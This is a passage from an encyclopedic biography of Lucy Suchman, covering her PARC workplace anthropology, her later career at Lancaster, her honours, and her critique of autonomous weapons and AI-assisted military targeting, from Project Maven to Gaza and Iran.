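Xerox's managers gave a more favourable account. John Seely Brown, a computer scientist who became PARC's director in 1990, had backed social scientists since his arrival in 1978. In 1982 he showed executives a film of two men failing to make two-sided copies. The men were the computational linguist Ron Kaplan and Allen Newell, the AI pioneer who had helped formulate the planning model, but one executive guessed that they came "off the loading dock". Brown said the copier films taught Xerox that "it's technology in use that creates value". MIT Technology Review reported that PARC's anthropology had brought the company and its customers millions in benefits,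 and that easier-to-use displays had helped cut the average time for clearing a paper jam from 28 minutes to under one.

The best figures come from work outside Suchman's projects. Another PARC group, headed by Daniel Bobrow, developed Eureka, a database in which French repair technicians shared tips. In a large trial, it saved 5 to 10 per cent in parts and labour. MIT Technology Review says that Orr's research helped to inspire Eureka, while Szymanski and Whalen credit the computer scientist Olivier Raiman with discovering the informal sharing behind it. The magazine gives no comparable figure for the airport, the law firm or Caltrans.

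Szymanski and Whalen, who did this kind of research at Xerox, value the group mainly for giving ethnography a permanent base in the company. Xerox laboratories in England, France and upstate New York also set up groups to study work, and researchers later trained the company's consultants in the methods. As insiders, Szymanski and Whalen have good reason to present this as a success, but Xerox funded such groups for decades, which it is unlikely to have done for publicity alone.

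### Anthropology as a brand

Suchman thought publicity was part of what attracted businesses to anthropology. In *Anthropology as ‘Brand’* (2007), she asked what businesses were buying when they took it up. The *New York Times* had run a story about corporate anthropologists in February 1991, and for the next fifteen years newspapers and magazines kept reporting on them as if they were new. When a *Business Week* reporter asked her for an interview on the subject in 2005, she declined and pointed out that his magazine had already covered it.

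Suchman drew on Naomi Klein's argument that in the 1980s corporations came to believe that their real business was producing brands and that products were secondary. A company whose goods differ little from its rivals' has to give customers some other reason to care about the goods, so it wants to know about its customers' lives. Anthropologists had a reputation for intimate knowledge of distant peoples and seemed to promise the same knowledge of customers. Employing them also made a company look innovative. Reporters liked the idea because an anthropologist's interest could make an ordinary office seem exotic. Suchman suspected that anthropologists might even help keep producers and customers apart by standing between them and making their contact manageable.

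Suchman had felt some of this at PARC, where computer scientists would call out "Here come the anthropologists!" when several of them walked down the hall together. The group eventually had satin gang jackets made with its name on them.

Her evidence is largely headlines and Klein's history of marketing, which better show how the press saw corporate anthropologists than why managers hired them. The MIT Technology Review article on her list fits her argument, since it describes researchers stalking offices "as if they were deep in the African bush". But it also describes patents and repair databases, which are hard to explain as branding. In *Consuming Anthropology*, Suchman made the related complaint that business expects academic disciplines to change before it will treat them as useful.

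### The end of the group

By the late 1990s the group belonged to a laboratory called Knowledge and Practices, and managers had adopted much of its language. Gross and Suchman record Suchman's view that the managers meant something different by it and became less tolerant of the differences. The managers wanted short-term returns for shareholders and "the next billion-dollar app". Researchers now had to judge the market for their own ideas, a change Blomberg had described in the essay "Reinventing the Researcher as Entrepreneur". Suchman was happy to work with a market analyst but said she was not qualified to be one.

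She was most troubled that PARC presented the new programme as a duty to the community, which turned a researcher's existing commitments into a "personal agenda". When her immediate manager accused her of being "resistant to change", she answered that she was resisting things that would shut down the changes she had been working for. This is her side of the dispute, but she was already giving it in 1999, while she still worked at PARC.

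Blomberg later came across the same phrase at IBM, where managers applied it to workers who would not adopt a new workflow tool. She found that the tool gave these workers extra tasks while other people got the benefits. Use rose quickly after her colleagues added a display that the workers themselves found helpful.

The group disbanded in 2000. Suchman (2011), in *Work Practice and Technology*, recalls that its members marked the end with a three-day symposium on "the next twenty years of research", attended by more than a hundred people from North America, Europe, Japan and Australia. Suchman moved to Lancaster University, at first half-time. Blomberg went to the consulting company Sapient, and in 2002 to IBM. At PARC, the sociologists Marilyn and Jack Whalen, who had arrived around 1999, led more applied studies of work, and Jordan stayed on as a consultant. The anthropologist Susan Anderson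 had set up a similar team at Xerox's research centre in Webster, New York, and that team later took the name Work Practice and Technology.

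## Lancaster University, honours, and work on military AI

Suchman found her half-time post at Lancaster "enormously liberating". Gross and Suchman record that she realised only after leaving PARC how much she had bent herself to fit in there. Her new colleagues in the Sociology Department worked on feminist theory, gender, and science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use science and technology. She said she would never have got a job in an anthropology department, because anthropology, which she loved, tended to be orthodox.

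She joined Lancaster University's Centre for Science Studies and Centre for Gender Studies. According to the university, her courses included "Virtual Cultures" and "Gender, Sexuality and Society" for undergraduates and "Anthropology of Cybercultures" for postgraduates. A biography published in May 2019 gives her title as professor, and by April 2021 she was professor emerita.

Suchman had not thought of herself as a feminist in the 1970s or 1980s. She came to feminism by reading, above all Donna Haraway and the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that people produce gender by continually acting it out. Butler's argument was close to what Suchman had learned from Garfinkel about social structure. In Suchman, Gerst and Krämer (2019), *If You Want to Understand the Big Issues*, she points out that Garfinkel's 1967 book has a chapter on how a young person called Agnes managed to live as a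 woman. She thought ethnomethodologists and feminists had much in common, though they had often seen each other as opponents.

She applied the same thinking to the military, asking what people do, and with what equipment, to make somebody count as a friend or an enemy. At PARC she had watched people at work, as when K and R sorted out an invoice, but she found no way to do ethnography among soldiers, mainly for lack of access. She has relied instead on official documents, journalism and archives. This affects how far her conclusions reach, because she knows military targeting mostly from what its promoters and investigators have written.

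### Honours and the 4S presidency

In 2002 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia gave Suchman its Benjamin Franklin Medal in Computer and Cognitive Science for applying the concept of situated action to models of the mind. Marvin Minsky received the medal in 2001 and John McCarthy in 2003. Both were founders of AI, and Suchman had disputed that field's account of human action.

| Year | Honour | Given by |
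|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Excellence in Science and Technology Award | Xerox Corporate Research Group |
| 2002 | Benjamin Franklin Medal | Franklin Institute |
| 2002 | Diana Forsythe Prize, for feminist anthropology of work, science and technology | American Anthropological Association |
| 2005 | Outstanding Contribution to Research Award | American Sociological Association, section on communication and information technologies |
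| 2010 | Lifetime Research Award | SIGCHI, the Association for Computing Machinery's group on human–computer interaction |
| 2011 | Honorary doctorate | Malmö University |
| 2014 | John Desmond Bernal Prize, for major contributions to STS | Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) |
| 2017 or 2018 | Honorary doctorate | Maastricht University |

Her Lancaster profile leaves out the Forsythe Prize and dates the Maastricht doctorate to 2017, while other biographies give 2018.

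Suchman was president of 4S, the international scholarly society for STS, in 2016 and 2017. Klett and Schütz (2019) published a video interview with her, *Oral History Booth 2018 Lucy Suchman*, from the society's 2018 meeting in Sydney.

### From nuclear weapons to robot arms control

Suchman came of age during the Vietnam War and was at PARC when the Reagan administration announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. The Pentagon was also starting a programme to bring AI into all the armed forces. In an interview with Hendrix (2021) in *AI and National Security*, she described how she and PARC colleagues, particularly the computer scientist Severo Ornstein, responded by organising Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The group first campaigned against automating the command and control of nuclear weapons. She sat on its board from 1982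 to 1990.

She still uses an argument from that period by the computer scientist David Parnas. Tests can show that a program meets its specification, but only repeated use under real conditions can show that the specification fits those conditions, and nobody can rehearse a nuclear war. Suchman has written that the United States abandoned the missile shield partly for this reason, though its cost and the end of the Cold War also counted against it.

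At Lancaster she joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers who want a treaty against autonomous weapons, and became an adviser to the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI. She regards arms control as important but limiting. It means accepting that states will stay armed and trying to prevent the worst, which in her view is automating the identification of targets.

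### Telling combatants from civilians

In April 2016 Suchman testified in Geneva at a United Nations meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Her briefing paper, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), defines them as robotic weapons that, once activated, can select and attack human targets without further human intervention. She left out defensive systems that respond to an unambiguous signal from an incoming device. Her argument runs as follows:

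1. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians, so whoever uses force must first distinguish them from combatants.
2. The law doesn't define a civilian in a way that a program could apply. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially says that a civilian is anyone who is not a combatant.
3. Soldiers make up for this with situational awareness, the military term for knowing what is going on around one. They judge how the rule applies in circumstances that nobody could have listed beforehand.
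4. A machine acting on its own needs its designers to specify those circumstances unambiguously.
5. Designers can do that where they control the surroundings, as on an assembly line. In combat, opponents work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave.
6. Autonomous weapons therefore can't comply with the law, and states should prohibit them.

The third step applies her theory of plans to law. A rule of war has to be vague, like the canoeist's planned route through the rapids, and it works because competent people fill in what it leaves out.

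A camera or heat sensor may detect a person, but fighters today often wear no uniform to set them apart from civilians. Face recognition works only for people already in a database, and profiles of suspicious behaviour produce false matches. Suchman told Hendrix that image recognition succeeds with cats and dogs because those categories are stable and familiar, whereas classifying someone as a "terrorist" is uncertain and may get them killed. Human Rights Watch raised the same concern in its *Statement on Humanitarian Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), expressing serious doubts that such weapons could adequately distinguish lawful targets.

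*Human-machine autonomies* (Suchman and Weber, 2016) treats autonomy as something that particular arrangements of people and machines make possible, not as a property of either alone. On this view, a person in charge of a weapon also needs the time and information to judge whether a target is lawful, which campaigners call "meaningful human control". Suchman warned in Geneva that automation takes away that time by speeding up fighting.

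The fourth step has weakened since 2016. Suchman expected machine learning to make no difference, because learning programs still depend on data in specified formats. But current general-purpose models can apply a loosely worded rule to an unfamiliar scene without anyone listing the conditions. The lack of reliable answers to train or test these models on is a more lasting difficulty. A picture of a man with a rifle doesn't show whether he is a fighter, a guard or a farmer, and after a strike there may be nobody on the ground to find out. This is a serious obstacle to trusting such a weapon, but it doesn't prove that no machine could ever make the distinction.

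### Closed worlds

Suchman developed the fifth step in *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022), a study of the Pentagon's plans for automating intelligence. She took the phrase "closed world" from the historian Paul Edwards, who used it for the Cold War vision of a world the United States could watch and control through computers. During the Vietnam War, for instance, American forces planted sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and tried to direct bombing from a command centre in Thailand. Suchman argues that AI has revived this vision because its techniques also need a closed world, where everything that matters arrives in a form the system can process.

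Suchman traces the military idea of situational awareness to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, devised as a model of combat. Later researchers built on it with theories that people match what they observe to situations they already know. Suchman objects that these models treat the battlefield as a source of information separate from the people fighting on it. In her view, military operations also change what they observe, and by killing civilians they help create the enemies that the next operation will look for.

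Her main contemporary example is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to link sensors and weapons across all the armed services. She notes that exercises for it use targets chosen in advance, which removes the hardest part of the problem. When companies asked in 2021 what kind of data a related AI project would involve, and how much, officials replied that these details were not yet available. The reply is weaker evidence than the exercises, since early contracts are often vague about systems that later work.

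Suchman worries that soldiers may also come to live in a closed world. Simulations are supposed to prepare them for what they will meet abroad, but she suspects that soldiers may carry the simulated world with them and become less open to what they find there. She has offered this as another way of interpreting military training, but has not tested it with a study of soldiers.

### Could machines do better than soldiers?

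The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, because robots feel no fear or anger and don't have to shoot first to protect themselves. He thinks they should be compared with actual soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities, rather than ideal ones.

At the 2016 Geneva meeting, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objected to bans based on current technology. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), CNAS asks "What if technology improves?" and points to the sensors that let self-driving cars avoid pedestrians. Suchman answers in her paper that predictions of improvement are not evidence and that those who want the weapons bear the burden of proof. Her argument is a good reason not to deploy a weapon that nobody has shown to be lawful,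 but it doesn't support her stronger claim that the problem is unsolvable.

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, made a similar case in 2021. He cited a study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan in which misidentification accounted for half the cases where a non-combatant or a protected site was hit. Humans had made all of those mistakes. Work called the idea that AI would identify targets better a hypothesis still to be proved, and said there was a "moral imperative" to pursue it.

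In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), Suchman separates two meanings of precision: whether a weapon hits what its operators aim at, and whether they were right to aim at it. Better guidance improves only the first. An automated system learns to identify targets using categories and data that the military supplies, so she expects it to reproduce the military's errors.

Suchman draws on the journalist Azmat Khan, who examined more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes against Islamic State and then investigated on the ground. Khan found far higher death rates than the military had recorded, and found that the military rarely investigated its mistakes or learned from them. These human failures don't refute Work's hypothesis, but they make it hard to test, because a military can't tell whether machines do better if it doesn't know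 whom it has already killed.

Suchman told Hendrix that identified "bad guys" made up around 2 per cent of those killed in remote operations. The figure appears to come from an estimate for drone strikes in Pakistan that counted only high-level militants and so left out many ordinary fighters.

### The Pentagon, Microsoft and Google

The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, invited Suchman to a workshop on ethical principles for AI. She found it hard to take part because everything she wanted to discuss was outside the terms of the discussion. She also worried that her presence would legitimize a project she disagreed with. She did make her point about the two meanings of precision at one of the board's public meetings.

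Microsoft asked her to be an ethics adviser on the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, its augmented-reality headset for infantry. She briefly saw this as "a fantastic ethnographic opportunity", but when she asked about the terms, she learned that she would never have been able to speak publicly about it.

She took a more direct part in the protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used machine learning to label objects in drone video. More than 3,100 Google employees objected to their company's work on it. In May 2018 ICRAC published an open letter supporting them. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* names Suchman as one of the letter's authors, with the philosopher Peter Asaro and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee who had become an academic.

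ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* asked Google to end the contract, to promise not to develop military technology or let the military use the personal data it held, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. The letter conceded that human analysts still reviewed Maven's results, but warned that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to drop the review. By 25 June it had 1,179 signatures, with Suchman's listed first. The other signatories included Ornstein, Austin Henderson, who had visited the photocopier's users with Suchman, and Kim Fortun, who succeeded her as president of 4S.

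Google gave up the contract that year and adopted principles that restricted its military and surveillance work. *Google Goes Mask Off*, by the No Tech for Apartheid campaign, describes the restrictions as a concession to the company's workers, and the academics' letter was only one part of that pressure. The Maven programme continued under the software company Palantir, as *Kill Chain* recounts, and Google later removed the restrictions.

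Suchman has also studied the Pentagon's funding of university research. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those for AI researchers. They argue that the funding enlists academics in preparing for war even when it pays for "basic" research.

### What "AI" refers to

Suchman thinks the term "AI" helps to sell these projects. In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), she asks why people treat AI as a single thing even while they argue about it. She defines AI as a label for techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets. On his website, the education researcher Downes praised this definition and quoted her claim that AI's promoters benefit from "strategic vagueness", because people who are unsure what the term means assume that somebody else knows.

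Suchman's favourite example is Jack Shanahan, the general who ran Project Maven and then the Pentagon's AI centre. When a reporter asked him to define AI, he struggled and gave Netflix and Amazon recommendations as examples instead. Suchman pointed out that those companies have a constant supply of orderly data and that a bad film recommendation doesn't hurt anyone.

The confusion Suchman describes is real, and it is useful to ask which technique a general means. But describing how a system works doesn't establish what it can do. In 2021 she told Hendrix that "really AI is data analytics", a phrase that gives little idea of what current models can do.

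Hendrix had asked her about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for warning that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. She replied that many people in the field doubted AI would ever exceed human capacities, but she didn't address how dangerous such an AI would be. In the 1980s she had campaigned against the risk that automated systems might help start a nuclear war, which didn't depend on superintelligence.

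She also criticised the idea that the United States is in an AI arms race with China. She argued that talk of a race makes investment seem compulsory, and that the investment then produces the race. By 2025 she was describing a new arms race herself. According to The Signal's *Terminators* (2025), she thought the coming weapons might outgun even the best-trained soldiers. She saw the danger in their shooting whatever they had been trained to shoot, which may be acceptable when the targets are tanks but not when they are people in a crowded city.

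### Gaza and Iran

In her 2025 essay on precision, Suchman also discusses the Israeli military's automated targeting in Gaza. She relies on the journalist Yuval Abraham, whose sources in Israeli intelligence described a program called Lavender. It scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and it marked some 37,000 as potential targets. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each, enough to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants.

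If Abraham's account is right, a person approved each of Lavender's targets, so the system falls outside the definition Suchman used in Geneva and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered it. Her warning about time applies better, because 20 seconds to approve a target leaves little room for judgement. By Abraham's account, the commanders also share responsibility, because they had loosened the limits on expected civilian deaths. Suchman quotes an Israeli spokesman as saying that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy", and concludes that the case for automated targeting had shifted from precision to speed.

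Her chapter "Il/legal War", in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), extends the idea of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic government. The broader idea includes questions that checking individual targets cannot settle, such as whether a country should be at war.

In March 2026, days into the American war on Iran, Suchman gave a guest lecture by video to doctoral students in Texas. UT Austin iSchool's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* (2026) reports that she returned to the subject of Project Maven, whose training images included a category called "ISIS pickup truck". She said that anyone can see the object is a truck, but nothing about the truck itself makes it an ISIS one. She also discussed the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous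 weapons.

The American military struck more than 13,000 targets in that war and used AI to help choose priorities and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). On 28 February a bomb hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 175 people, mostly young girls. The building had housed a military facility more than a decade earlier. By mid-April, investigators had not established whether American forces were responsible or whether AI had played any part.
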